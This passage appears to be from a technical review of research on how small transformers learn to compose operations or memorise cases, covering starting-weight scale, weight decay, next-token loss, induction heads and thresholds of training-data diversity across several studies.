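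The choice of numbers also prevents a model from reaching 50 by reusing another pair's total shift, because no other trained pair subtracts ten. The model has to work out how much each anchor subtracts. The trained pairs contain enough information for this, since (3, 3) subtracts four and (4, 4) subtracts sixteen, and halving these gives two and eight, which add up to ten.

Zhang and colleagues note that the held-out pair has no natural target, so 50 is not necessarily the correct answer. They use the test to find out which solution a model prefers. Five combinations of different anchors appear in training in both orders, and the order makes no difference in any of them. The training data contain one exception to the composing rule but none to the rule that order doesn't matter, so a person who had seen only these data might reasonably answer 54.

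### Small starting weights favour composing

In this study, the researchers drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

(1/d_in)^γ,

where d_in is the number of inputs to the layer. A larger γ means smaller starting weights. For a layer with 400 inputs, the embedding size of their single-head models, the standard deviation is 0.05 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.008 at γ = 0.8.

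Zhang and colleagues trained models of different depths on 900,000 sequences with many values of γ. They scored each model on the held-out pair (4, 3) twice, first counting x − 10 as correct and then x − 6. Small starting weights favoured x − 10, the composed answer. Larger ones favoured x − 6, and accuracy on that answer was close to 100% over part of the range. Deep models with still larger starting weights scored below 90% even on trained pairs, so their answers to (4, 3) mean little. Models with the GPT-2 architecture, which has several attention heads per layer, showed the same trend in four runs per setting, though over a narrower range of γ.

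The researchers trained each single-head model with nine learning rates (step sizes), and the maps show the highest accuracy for each of the two answers, averaged over three random starts. A setting could therefore score well on x − 10 at one learning rate and on x − 6 at another. The same selection applies to both answers everywhere on the map, so it can't easily explain their opposite trends. But it makes both regions look larger than they would at any single learning rate, and the maps don't show how reliably a given setting leads to either solution.

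The learning rate and weight decay, like the starting weights, influence whether a model learns to compose. In a three-layer model with γ = 0.5, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay both raised accuracy on the composed answer. For that experiment, Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving out both (3, 4) and (4, 3), because the deliberate error made training unstable at high learning rates.

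### What differs inside the two models

The two solutions use attention differently. Zhang and colleagues compared a two-layer model with γ = 0.5, which copies the mirror pair, with one with γ = 0.8, which composes. They gave both models the key item 99, followed by the anchor pair (4, 3).

In the copying model, the first layer combines the two anchors into a code for the pair and moves it to the last position. The second layer then brings in the key item. When the researchers plotted the pair codes for 10,000 sequences, mirror pairs such as (3, 4) and (4, 3) fell into the same cluster. The last feed-forward network has to link each combination of pair code and key item to an output.

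In the composing model, the first layer moves the key item to the positions of the two anchors. Each anchor can then combine with the item separately, and the second layer gathers both results at the last position.

The internal vectors fit this description. The item 30 followed by (2, 2) and the item 36 followed by (3, 3) both give 32. In the composing model, inputs that share an output in this way have nearly parallel vectors at the last position. In the copying model, their vectors have little in common, so its last network must learn to map many unrelated vectors to the same output. The composing model also has similar vectors for inputs that reach the same value after one anchor, such as 30 followed by a 2 and 33 followed by a 3, which both give 31.

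In the attention pattern, each anchor combines with the original key item and not with the other anchor's result, so the pattern doesn't show the model composing the anchors by applying one operation and then the other. Combining each anchor separately is enough for additions, where the total change is the sum of the two parts, but it might not work for operations whose order matters. For example, if one anchor doubled the item and another added one, starting from 30 would give 61 or 62, depending on the order. All four anchors in these experiments add or subtract, so the results don't show whether the models could learn such operations.

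The two models' weights also look different. In the composing model, many neurons in the first layer's query matrix have weights that point in a few shared directions. The researchers call this condensation, and it makes a large network behave more like a small one. The copying model shows no obvious condensation.

The composing model's embeddings also lie in numerical order, with steps of 3 along one direction and 4 along another. The model can learn this order only from the operations. The steps match the differences between the operations, which are 4 between +5 and +1, 3 between +1 and −2, and 6, or twice 3, between −2 and −8. The copying model's embeddings have no such structure.

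All of this evidence is observational. Condensed weights and ordered embeddings occur together with composing, but the experiment doesn't establish that they cause it.

### Four operations or ten pairs

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a model has to store. Small weights must grow during training before the model can fit the data, and learning four single operations requires the least growth. With larger starting weights, they argue, the model instead learns ten mappings, four for pairs that repeat an anchor and six for combinations of different anchors, regardless of order. With the largest starting weights, it stores the output for each training case and fails even on new cases of the pairs it was trained on.

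Four operations don't quite fit the training data, because they give −10 for (3, 4) where the data require −6. A model that composes them therefore needs four operations and one exception, which is still less to learn than ten separate mappings. With 80 possible key items, ten tables would have 800 entries and four would have 320. If the embeddings are in numerical order, an operation may need only a direction and a distance instead of a table.

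The account is plausible, but it rests on only one held-out pair. Every other pair was in training, so the test can't show whether the copying model would treat other combinations the same way. It also doesn't show what would happen with a different deliberate error, such as one much closer to −10.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, tested the explanation better by drawing a prediction from it. They changed the outputs of one or more anchor pairs to break the composing rule, making the same change for both orders of a pair. If a model with small starting weights shares four operations among all pairs, each violation should make the data harder to fit. A model that stores pairs separately should fit outputs that break the rule as easily as those that follow it.

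The results matched. Averaged over nine runs per setting, training time increased with the number of violations at γ = 0.8 but stayed roughly the same at γ = 0.5.

When the researchers changed only (1, 2) and (2, 1), the models with small starting weights were also slow to learn (1, 1) and (2, 2), whose outputs were regular. Shared operations would explain this delay. Training on the false total shifts the 1's operation away from its correct value, and (1, 1) uses that operation twice, so its error is twice as large. A table with a separate entry for each pair would not explain the delay.

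### When both orders are missing

The same 2025 paper also removes the mirror pair from the main test, so the training data leave out both (3, 4) and (4, 3). All other pairs follow the rule. The model has no mirror pair to copy, and the correct answer is clearly x − 10.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on a GPT-2 model with ten layers of ten heads each. They also checked whether the model gives the same answer to (3, 4) and (4, 3), whether or not that answer is right. With weight decay fixed, the results changed with the starting weights as follows:

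| Starting weights | New cases of trained pairs | Held-out pairs | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest | poor | poor | not informative |
| fairly large | good | poor | often not |
| fairly small | good | poor | usually |
| smallest | good | good | yes |

The models in the last row are the best evidence so far that a small transformer can combine anchors into a new pair, because copying is impossible and no trained pair produces the same shift. Stronger weight decay moved models in the same direction as smaller starting weights did. Each point in the heatmap for these two settings is an average of three runs.

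Models with fairly small starting weights get the missing pairs wrong, but they make the same mistake in both orders, although neither order appeared in training. So they have learned something general, that order doesn't matter, without learning what each anchor does. Zhang and colleagues describe such solutions as memorised mappings. That seems right for the totals of the trained pairs, but the model also treats both orders alike for a pair whose total it hasn't stored.

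This study also intervened on two-layer models, blocking the second anchor's information and comparing the resulting outputs. In the composing model, inputs with the same intermediate value then gave similar outputs, as 30 with anchor 2 and 33 with anchor 3 should. In the models that handled only trained pairs, the similarity was low, even when these models treated mirror pairs alike. The composing model therefore computes something that corresponds to a single anchor's operation, even though it was trained only on the combined result of both anchors.

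To compare the complexity of the models, the researchers measured the stable rank of the first layer's query matrix:

R(A) = ‖A‖_F² / ‖A‖₂².

Stable rank is the sum of the squares of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, divided by the square of the largest one. A matrix that acts equally in 100 directions has a stable rank of 100, and one that acts in only one direction has a stable rank of 1. The stable rank fell as the models moved from performing poorly on all new cases to composing. This agrees with the claim that composing models are simpler, but it describes only one weight matrix, not the whole computation.

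### Predicting the noise as well

In all these experiments, the models were trained to predict only the answer. Ordinary language models are trained to predict every next token, and that difference alone can change which solution a model learns.

Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, returned to the version with the deliberate error, in which (3, 4) subtracts six and (4, 3) is missing. They put the answer at the end of each sequence as token x_T and compared two losses:

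answer only: −log P(x_T | earlier tokens)

every token: −(1/T) Σ log P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t), summed over t from 1 to T − 1.

Transformers with three to eight layers favoured x − 6 when trained only on the answer and x − 10 when trained on every token, including the answer. This preference for composing became stronger with depth. It appeared even though most of the additional targets were random noise items that no model can predict. The starting weights had a standard scale and there was no weight decay, so changing the loss was enough to switch the solution. The results come from three runs per setting.

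Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to the noise, which they think acts as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting details too closely. At first, the model learns the overall distribution of the tokens. Once it can't predict the noise any better, the gradient from those predictions shrinks, and the model starts learning to predict the answer and gradually finds the composed solution.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Models trained first on everything except the answer, and then on the answer alone, generalised better than models trained on the answer from the start. The first stage does not train the model to give the correct answer, so its benefit must come from how it prepares the weights for the second.

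But the other tokens are partly predictable. A sequence always has two anchors in a row, so the token after the first anchor must also be an anchor. Learning to predict it could teach the model that the four anchors belong together, separately from the items. Training with the noise items in the loss but not the anchors would show how much this contributes.

Training on every token also made models less sensitive to random changes in their embeddings. On the anchor task, these models kept the composed solution despite such changes, while accuracy dropped sharply in models trained only on the answer.

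### Tests on less artificial data

The researchers also tested whether the same settings help outside anchor tasks. The closest equivalent to a missing pair is in SCAN, a set of simple commands that a model translates into actions. In the version they used, "turn left" appears in training only by itself, and the test consists of longer commands that include it. Models with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better than those with large starting weights and weak weight decay at every training set size.

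In COGS, a model has to interpret sentences, and the harder test combines familiar parts in new ways. With 20,000 training examples, both kinds of model scored above 99% on ordinary test sentences but differed considerably on the new combinations. As in the anchor task, a standard test alone would not have shown this difference.

Zhang and colleagues trained models to add two numbers from 0 to 999, but held out all sums in which both numbers lie between 400 and 600 for testing. This removed the nearest training examples a model might imitate. Models with small starting weights or strong weight decay generally did well on the held-out sums, while models with the opposite settings did not generalise perfectly.

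The SCAN and COGS comparison changes the starting weights and the weight decay together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The data are also largely artificial, except in an experiment on text and computer code. There, GPT-2 Medium models with smaller starting weights predicted the next token better after training on 40 billion tokens. Their advantage appeared after about two billion tokens on code alone, but only after about 30 billion on a mixture of code and Wikipedia. The researchers take this as a sign that small weights suit reasoning, but better prediction of code could have many causes, and the experiment doesn't separately test combinations the models hadn't seen.

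The complexity study extends the comparison to a model that generates small pictures of coloured shapes. It was trained on only four of the eight combinations of colour, shape and size. When prompted for a small red circle, which was not among the four, it produced a triangle if training had started from the default weights and a circle if it had started from smaller ones. This model is a different kind of network, so the result suggests that the effect isn't specific to anchors or to transformers.

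Lin and colleagues compared training losses on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems with true-or-false answers. GPT-2 models trained to predict every token reached 100% accuracy, while those trained to predict only the answer reached around 80%, where guessing gives 50%. On one-step problems whose questions were absent from training, the first group scored nearly 100% and the second about 70%. Both groups struggled with two-step problems whose questions were absent from training.

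In a modified version of the problems, each question always had the same answer in training, but the test gave facts that led to the opposite answer. This makes it easy to see when a model recalls a stored answer instead of using the facts. At first, all the models did very well on the test. Then the models trained only on answers began to recall the stored answer for each question, and their accuracy fell. The other models stayed close to 100% for much longer.

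The advantage of predicting every token depends on the task and on whether the model is already trained. On text classification, the two losses gave similar results, and training on answers alone was slightly faster on some datasets. Answer-only training was also clearly faster when the researchers started from a GPT-2 model already trained on ordinary text. They conclude that predicting every token is useful early in training, and that answer-only training suits later fine-tuning.

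All of these studies come from one group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They have overlapping authors and use much the same set of four additions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups using different tasks would be.

### A circuit for operations defined in the sequence

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026), from another group, examines a different kind of combination. Its transformer has to work out what an operation does from examples in its input and then apply it to new arguments, whereas in the anchor tasks so far, the weights have to store what each anchor does.

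The input might state that A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". S is an operation that rearranges its two arguments. From this one example, the model must infer that S returns the second argument, then the first, then the second again. The answer to "A S B" is then "blue red blue". S may stand for a different rearrangement in another sequence, so storing its meaning in the weights would be useless. In the anchor task, S would be an anchor whose operation changes between sequences.

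The model has two layers that process the input and two that produce the output, each with eight attention heads. After training on 10,000 such problems, it solved 94% of 2,000 new ones. Some of the test symbols and operations had appeared in training, but never in the same overall combination.

Tang and colleagues traced the answer back through the attention heads. They disabled heads and measured how well the rest of the circuit still worked, which gives causal evidence for each step. The procedure they found has three parts:

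1. In the example "B S D gives pink blue pink", each colour on the right attends to its symbol on the left and takes over that symbol's place. The output becomes "third, first, third", counting the S as the second token.
2. In the question "A S B", the symbols pass on their new places to their colours, so red becomes "first" and blue becomes "third".
3. The model then reads the pattern "third, first, third" and outputs the colour that now has each place, which gives "blue red blue".

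The model turns the example into a pattern of positions and fills those positions with new colours. It doesn't use the example's colours after the first step and never has to represent what S means, so one procedure covers a whole family of operations. The researchers could also predict how editing the model's internal activations would change its output, and they found the same circuit in a second model with different settings.

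This is a more general rule than four stored additions, since the model can use an operation after a single example. But the procedure works only because every operation in the task rearranges and repeats its arguments, which is all that a pattern of places can express. An anchor that means "add five" doesn't select a token from the input, so the circuit could not carry it out. The example also doesn't require the model to apply two operations in a row, which is what the missing anchor pairs test.

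## How varied must the training data be for a general procedure to form?

A transformer can do well on a training set with only a few distinct cases by memorising them, but with enough distinct cases it tends to learn a general procedure. The number needed varies by task, and researchers have found the changeover at about a hundred cases in one task and above sixteen thousand in another. In the experiments above, models generalised better when trained with a wider range of gaps or more symbols. The studies below vary the number of different segments, tasks or classes in the training data.

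### Copying a repeated segment

The closest of these studies to an anchor task is by Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Song and colleagues' paper in February 2025. Their sequences have 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64, and each contains the same segment of 10 to 19 tokens twice, surrounded by random noise:

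(noise, segment, noise, segment, noise).

The model predicts every next token. In the second copy, each token is an anchor for the one after it, so if A, B, C appeared earlier and the sequence has now reached A, B, the answer is C. No marker shows where the second copy begins, and tokens also recur by chance, so the first few tokens of the second copy are hard to predict. Song and colleagues exclude these tokens when counting errors.

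In training, the tokens follow a power law, so some are much more common than others. The out-of-distribution test makes all tokens equally likely and lengthens the segment to 25 tokens, but it has no held-out anchor, because any of the 64 tokens could appear in a training segment.

The main model has two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward network. Trained on fresh segments at every step, it first learned only which tokens were common. This lowered its error on ordinary sequences but not on the out-of-distribution ones. Around step 2,000, both errors dropped sharply. A one-layer model was still predicting from token frequencies alone after 20,000 steps.

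Song and colleagues then trained models on segments drawn only from a fixed pool. Models with a pool of 1,000 segments learned to copy. Models with pools closer to 750 needed more training steps, and those with fewer than about 740 segments failed to generalise well within 20,000 steps. Models with small pools still made few errors on ordinary sequences, so they had memorised the segments.

A model that has stored a pool of 100 segments can recognise one from a few tokens and continue it from memory. This works even in the first copy, where there is nothing to copy from yet, so memorising can give better predictions on such data than the copying rule. A shortage of anchors can't easily explain the failure. The pool contains about 1,450 tokens, an average of 23 for each entry in the vocabulary, so most tokens would have served as anchors.

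Longer training might also move the threshold of 740 segments. Training for 20,000 steps with 50 sequences per step uses a million sequences, so each of 740 segments appears about 1,350 times.

### Measuring the copying circuit

Song and colleagues used several measures to follow the two halves of the induction circuit during training. Let A_{t,s} be the attention that position *t* gives to position *s*. The previous-token score is the average over test sequences of

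(1/(T − 1)) Σ A_{t,t−1}, summed over t from 2 to T.

They compute it for the first layer on completely random tokens, so that only position can guide the attention. The induction score, for the second layer, is the average of

(1/|I|) Σ A_{t,t−D+1}, summed over the positions t in I,

where I is the set of positions in the second copy and D is the distance between the two copies. If the copies start at positions 10 and 40, then D = 30, and position 42 should attend to position 13, which comes right after its counterpart at position 12. Either score is 1 if all the attention goes to the expected place.

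The other measures use the weights directly. In the notation used above for the induction circuit, let

W = W_QK² W_OV¹,

which combines what the first layer writes with what the second layer compares. The token matching ratio is the share of tokens *j* for which

e_jᵀ W e_k is largest when k = j.

The ratio is the share of tokens whose best match is their own copy, so a ratio of 1 means that the matching works for the whole vocabulary.

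The subspace matching score measures whether the second layer reads from the directions into which the first layer writes. Let the columns of U be the ten directions that the second layer's query-key matrix reads most strongly, and those of V the ten into which the first layer's output-value matrix writes most strongly. The score is

σ_max(UᵀV),

the largest singular value of UᵀV. It equals the cosine of the smallest angle between the two sets of directions, and it is 1 if they share a direction. The scale is a little deceptive, though. Two random sets of ten directions in 64 dimensions would already score about 0.7, so only values well above that show that the layers have aligned. Song and colleagues also tried an average over all ten singular values, for which the random level is about 0.4, and found much the same pattern.

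They add a diagonal score, which compares the diagonal entries of W with the rest:

z = (mean of the diagonal − mean of all entries) / standard deviation of all entries.

For a 64-by-64 matrix, *z* can't exceed √63, or about 7.9, and it reaches this value when W is a positive multiple of the identity matrix.

The measures rose abruptly at about the time the errors fell. They behaved similarly with a pool of 1,000 segments. With a pool of 100 they behaved very differently, and the attention patterns did not follow the repetition in a test sequence. Larger models, with up to eight layers of eight heads, showed the same sudden drop in error.

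Song and colleagues interpret W as a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise, but the earlier calculation with random vectors showed that a long list of separate matches can look much the same. With 64 matches in 64 dimensions, a token missing from the list would still get about half the score of a token on it. The measures show that the model matches tokens, but not how well it would match a new one.

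Song and colleagues also removed the 50 strongest induction heads from pretrained language models. This lowered accuracy far more than removing 50 random heads did on tasks with arbitrary symbols for names or labels, but it made little difference on the same tasks in ordinary English.

### Storing each case or learning one procedure

Competition between memorising segments and learning a general copying procedure would explain why the pool size matters. A model has to memorise each segment separately, and a larger pool leaves fewer training examples for each. In a million sequences, each segment appears 10,000 times with a pool of 100 but only 1,000 times with a pool of 1,000. Every sequence gives practice in copying, whichever segment it contains. A larger pool therefore slows memorising much more than it slows learning the procedure.

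Memorising and copying also interfere with each other. Once a model predicts well from memory, it makes few errors that could teach it to copy. An early lead for memorising can then become permanent, even if the model has room for both solutions.

The most recent detailed test of this idea is *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, an April 2026 preprint by Gibson, Cui and Reddy. Its sequences come from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A chain with ten states can be described by a table of 100 probabilities. The researchers draw K such tables before training and generate each training sequence from one of them. They generate the test sequences from new tables.

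The current state is a kind of anchor here, except that several states can follow it, with different probabilities. A model can estimate these by counting what followed the same state earlier in the sequence. If the current state μ has occurred n_μ times before and state τ came next m_{τμ} times, the best general prediction is

P(τ | μ) = (m_{τμ} + 1) / (n_μ + 10).

For example, if the current state has occurred 20 times and state 7 followed it eight times, state 7 gets a probability of 9/30, or 30%. The same calculation works for any table, including a new one.

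A model that has stored the training tables can instead work out which of them produced the sequence. Its prediction is

P(τ | μ) = Σ_k p_k T⁽ᵏ⁾_{τμ},

where p_k is the probability that the sequence came from table *k* and T⁽ᵏ⁾_{τμ} is the stored probability of moving from μ to τ.

On training data, the stored tables give better predictions than counting. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 tables, an ideal memorising predictor comes close to its best performance after about 100 states. Counting needs about 10,000 states to do comparably well, and the model's usual training sequences have only 256. A model that generalises here therefore has a higher training loss than an ideal memorising predictor would.

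### The memorising and generalising circuits

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with a feed-forward network in each layer. They traced the circuits by blocking one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed.

The generalising circuit is an induction circuit. The current state has usually appeared several times before, and the second layer averages over all the states that followed those earlier appearances, which gives the frequencies used in the counting formula.

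The memorising circuit also begins by copying the previous state, but its second layer doesn't look for a match. The first feed-forward network turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code λ, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i).

The researchers call φ a task vector because it identifies the table that produced the sequence. The last feed-forward network combines φ with the current state to look up the stored probabilities.

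Replacing the task vector for a sequence from one table with the vector for a sequence from another made the model's predictions follow the second table. This is causal evidence that the vector carries the table's identity. A high previous-token score alone is weak evidence of generality, since both circuits use a previous-token head.

Counting and memorising each have a cruder form that uses only how often single states occur. All the models began with crude counting, which predicts common states regardless of the current one. Park, Lubana and colleagues had described the same progression in 2024, and Gibson and colleagues reproduced it before tracing the circuits. What a model learns next depends on K:

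| Number of training tables K | Next solution | Solution after much longer training |
|---|---|---|
| below about 94 | memorising | memorising |
| about 94 to 7,000 | counting with an induction circuit | memorising |
| above about 7,000 | counting with an induction circuit | the same, by extrapolation |

In the middle range, the general procedure appears first but does not last.

### Speed at the first threshold, capacity at the second

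The first threshold, at about 94 tables, seems to depend on which circuit forms faster. Above it, the induction circuit took about the same number of steps to form regardless of K, while memorising became slower as K grew. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with K = 94 that differed only in their random starts. Some developed the induction circuit fairly early, while the rest still had not after 50,000 steps.

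Their simplified account of this split treats the model as a mixture of two circuits:

P = ϑ P_a + (1 − ϑ) P_b.

P_a and P_b are the probabilities that the two circuits give to the correct next state, and ϑ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the first circuit. For a loss of −log P, training changes ϑ in proportion to

(P_a − P_b) / P.

The circuit that currently predicts better gains weight. The learning signal for each circuit is also multiplied by that circuit's weight, ϑ for circuit *a* and 1 − ϑ for circuit *b*, so the weaker circuit learns more slowly as it loses weight. A small lead early in training can decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would have been better in the end.

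The researchers tested this by changing how fast each circuit was learned. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the last feed-forward network the identity of the table in use raised it about tenfold. Slowing the learning left the architecture unchanged, so a lack of capacity can't explain the doubling.

A rough calculation supports this. Each table has 90 free numbers, because the ten probabilities for each current state must add up to one, so 94 tables contain about 8,500. The model has roughly 91,000 weights, so it probably had room for many more tables when it began to rely more on counting.

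The second threshold, at about 7,000 tables, does seem to reflect capacity. Gibson and colleagues measured how long it took after the induction circuit formed for the training loss to fall below the best that counting can achieve. This delay grew roughly as

1 / (K₂ − K)²,

and the best fit gave K₂ ≈ 7,000. A separate extrapolation, from the share of tables each model had memorised, gave about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations from only four runs per setting, so the threshold is much less certain than the first.

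To find the bottleneck, the researchers built a smaller network with only the essential parts of the memorising circuit. Removing a hidden layer from the final network, which looks up the probabilities, cut the number of tables it could usefully store by a factor of ten. Changing the depth of the network that encodes the pairs made little difference. The main limit therefore seems to be retrieving a table, since recognising it is comparatively easy.

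This circuit can generalise. The smaller network couldn't form an induction head, but with a task vector of about 100 dimensions or more and enough different tables, it learned to predict from the sequence's own statistics. A model without an induction head therefore hasn't necessarily memorised its training data.

### Earlier results on classes and regression tasks

Interest in variety began largely with Chan and colleagues' experiments with handwritten characters. As they increased the share of "bursty" training sequences, where the final character's class also appears in the context, the model became better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning.

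When 90% of sequences were bursty, increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 improved in-context learning each time. The extra classes were rotated and mirrored copies of the images. The model with 1,600 classes was much slower to memorise labels even after the same number of examples per class, so having fewer examples per class does not fully explain the weaker in-weights learning. The last increase is harder to interpret because some characters are symmetrical, so a rotated or mirrored copy can show the same image with a different label. In a separate experiment, giving each class several possible labels had a similar effect to adding classes.

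Reading comprehension is already as bursty as it can be, because the queried anchor always appears earlier in the sequence. The number of different anchors is then the closer parallel to the number of classes in Chan and colleagues' work.

The frequencies of the classes also mattered. In a Zipfian distribution, the probability of the class with rank *x* is proportional to

1/x^α.

When the exponent α is 0, all classes are equally common, and a larger α concentrates the data on a few. With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of the draws. Here, models learned those ten classes in their weights and still used the context for new classes. With no skew, they learned only to use the context, and with much more skew, they lost the ability to use it. Chan and colleagues note that an exponent near 1 also describes word frequencies in natural languages, though the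 best value may depend on the training setup.

In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning…* (2023), Reddy reproduced these effects with a small attention-only network and simpler data. In that study, in-context learning came from an induction head that formed suddenly and then competed with in-weights learning. The later work on Markov chains added feed-forward networks, which the full memorising circuit needs.

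A sharp threshold appeared in Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each of their tasks is a hidden vector **w** of eight numbers. The model sees up to 16 examples of an input **x** and an output

y = **w** · **x** + noise,

and predicts the output for each input from the examples before it. The training data use M different vectors, while the test draws new ones.

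There are again two ideal predictors. One has stored the M training vectors and averages them, giving vector **w**_i a weight proportional to

exp(−(1/2σ²) Σ_j (y_j − **w**_i · **x**_j)²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A stored vector gets more weight the better it fits the examples. The other predictor, ridge regression, estimates **w** from the examples alone:

**ŵ** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

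The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, and y lists their outputs.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the stored-vector predictor and did poorly on new vectors. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by adding sequences per task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. The extra data brought the model closer to the stored-vector predictor with up to 16,384 tasks, but closer to ridge regression with 32,768 or more. A smaller model had its threshold at about 2,900 tasks.

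More layers, wider embeddings and more dimensions in the regression problem all raised the threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered it, which is consistent with weight decay favouring the more general solution on anchor pairs.

Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning, because their models did better on new tasks than such inference would allow. They define their threshold by the effect of more training data, so it resembles the Markov-chain study's second threshold, where capacity matters, more than its first. If larger models can store more tasks, their threshold should be higher.

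### Why the thresholds differ

The numbers count different things and come from models of different sizes:

| Study | What the researchers count | Changeover | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | repeated segments | about 740 | 2 layers, 64 dimensions |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | about 94, then an estimated 7,000 | 2 layers, 64 dimensions |
| Raventós and colleagues, small model | regression tasks | about 2,900 | 4 layers, 64 dimensions |
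| Raventós and colleagues, larger model | regression tasks | 16,384 to 32,768 | 8 layers, 128 dimensions |
| Chan and colleagues | character classes | gradual improvement from 100 to 12,800 | 12 layers, 64 dimensions |

Storing 1,000 segments is not equivalent to storing 1,000 Markov chains, regression tasks or classes. A segment is a string of 10 to 19 tokens, a Markov chain has 90 free numbers, a regression task has eight, and a class combines one or more images with a label.

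The three groups also use different criteria, so they could have reported different numbers even with the same task and model. Song and colleagues ask whether a model generalises within 20,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues' first threshold depends on whether an induction head ever forms during training. Raventós and colleagues look at which way more data pushes the model.

The advantage of memorising over generalising also varies by task. In the regression task, thousands of stored vectors lie close together in the eight-dimensional space, so the best prediction from memory becomes close to that of ridge regression. With Markov chains, ideal memorising stayed more accurate than counting throughout the range that Gibson and colleagues calculated, so a model loses more training accuracy by generalising than it does in the regression task.

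The results also differ on whether variety affects how quickly a general procedure forms. Gibson and colleagues found that above the first threshold, the number of chains didn't affect how long the induction circuit took to form. In the copying task, models still generalised when the pool shrank from 1,000 to 750 segments, but they took longer. Perhaps the models had already partly memorised the segments, which weakened the signal for copying, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

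None of these thresholds measures how many anchors a model must train on before it can handle a new one. In the copying task, any token could be an anchor, and in the Markov chains, any of the ten states could be the current state, so adding segments or chains gave the models new combinations of tokens they already knew. The reading-comprehension task of Zhang and colleagues has only eight anchors, and more sequences built from those eight would not add any. To find a threshold for anchors, researchers would have to vary the number of tokens that serve as anchors while keeping the vocabulary, the model and the amount of training the same.

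## When in training does the general procedure appear, and does it last?

A general matching procedure usually appears suddenly, after a long stretch of training with little visible progress, and it can later disappear. Whether it lasts depends mainly on whether the training data also let the model answer from information stored in its weights, and on which method eventually gives the lower training loss.

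### Why matching appears suddenly

Neither half of an induction circuit is much use alone. Copying each token one place to the right doesn't improve the prediction until a second head compares the copies with the current token, and that head has little to compare until the copies exist. A toy calculation shows the effect. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of the two halves, and let the loss be

(1 − ab)².

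Gradient descent changes each strength in proportion to the other, so both grow very slowly while they are small. If both start at 0.001 and training moves in tiny steps, the product *ab* takes about 2.9 units of time to reach 0.1, but only another 1.1 to reach 0.9. Smaller starting values lengthen the plateau but don't change the speed of the final rise.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive when the general procedure appears for a task much like reading comprehension. The input is N item-label pairs followed by a query that repeats one of the items, and the model must return that item's label. All items and labels are random vectors, new in every sequence, so there is nothing to memorise. The position vectors are random too. Each label's position vector is its item's with the two halves swapped, which lets the first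 layer link the label to its item without relying on fixed places.

The transformer has two attention layers with one head each. Muşat and colleagues assume that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data favour no direction in space. They prove that training then changes only 19 independent numbers, however large the model is. In their experiments, just three of these became large, and together they form an induction head:

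| Number | What it does | Time until it forms |
|---|---|---|
| γ | outputs whatever the second layer retrieves | proportional to N |
| β | makes the query attend to the label whose copied item matches it | proportional to N² |
| α | makes each label attend to the item before it | proportional to N², just after β |

When the researchers trained only these three numbers, the head formed slightly sooner, so the other 16 don't seem to help it form. Each of the three multiplies a fixed matrix that treats all tokens alike, so the retrieval the head learns doesn't depend on which token is the anchor.

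The last step of the computation forms first. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly and returns an average of the whole context. This average includes the correct label, so passing it to the output is slightly better than outputting nothing, and γ grows. Predictions then improve if the second layer attends to the correct label. The untrained first layer also averages everything before each position, so every label contains a faint trace of its item. That trace is enough for β to start growing, but it weakens as the context gets longer. Once β and γ have grown, the gradient for α is strong and the head is soon complete.

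Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the head take about four times as long to form, and simulations matched this. The proof of this timing also assumes, among other things, that the inputs are perpendicular and that the query is always for the last pair, though the random position vectors prevent the model from exploiting that regularity. The exact quadratic relationship may not hold in ordinary training, but the account explains why a head can form abruptly even without a competing solution, like the sudden drop in errors in the copying task.

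Other models pass through cruder solutions first. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, with a different chain for each sequence. The models began by giving every state the same probability, then used the crude counting of single states described above, and then switched abruptly to counting which states had followed the current one. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the cruder counting may delay the final solution. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that their study assumes unlimited data, so memorising plays no part in this result.

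In Muşat and colleagues' task, a crude average of the context is a useful first step because it establishes γ. The two results are compatible, since a crude solution can build a part that the final circuit needs and still delay the other parts by removing some of the error that drives learning.

### Starting a recalled sequence and continuing it

A model can also learn different parts of the same recall task at different times. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, study sequences of five-number vectors, or states, produced by simple systems. Each system has a random matrix U that rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and each state follows from the one before:

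x_{i+1} = U x_i.

A training sequence switches between several systems. Each segment opens with a label, and when a system returns, it has the same label and continues from where it stopped. Each sequence has a new random assignment of labels to systems, so the model can't memorise what a label means. When a system returns, the model has to use the label as an anchor to find the system's last state, then apply an operation that it can learn only from the earlier segment, rather than copy a token.

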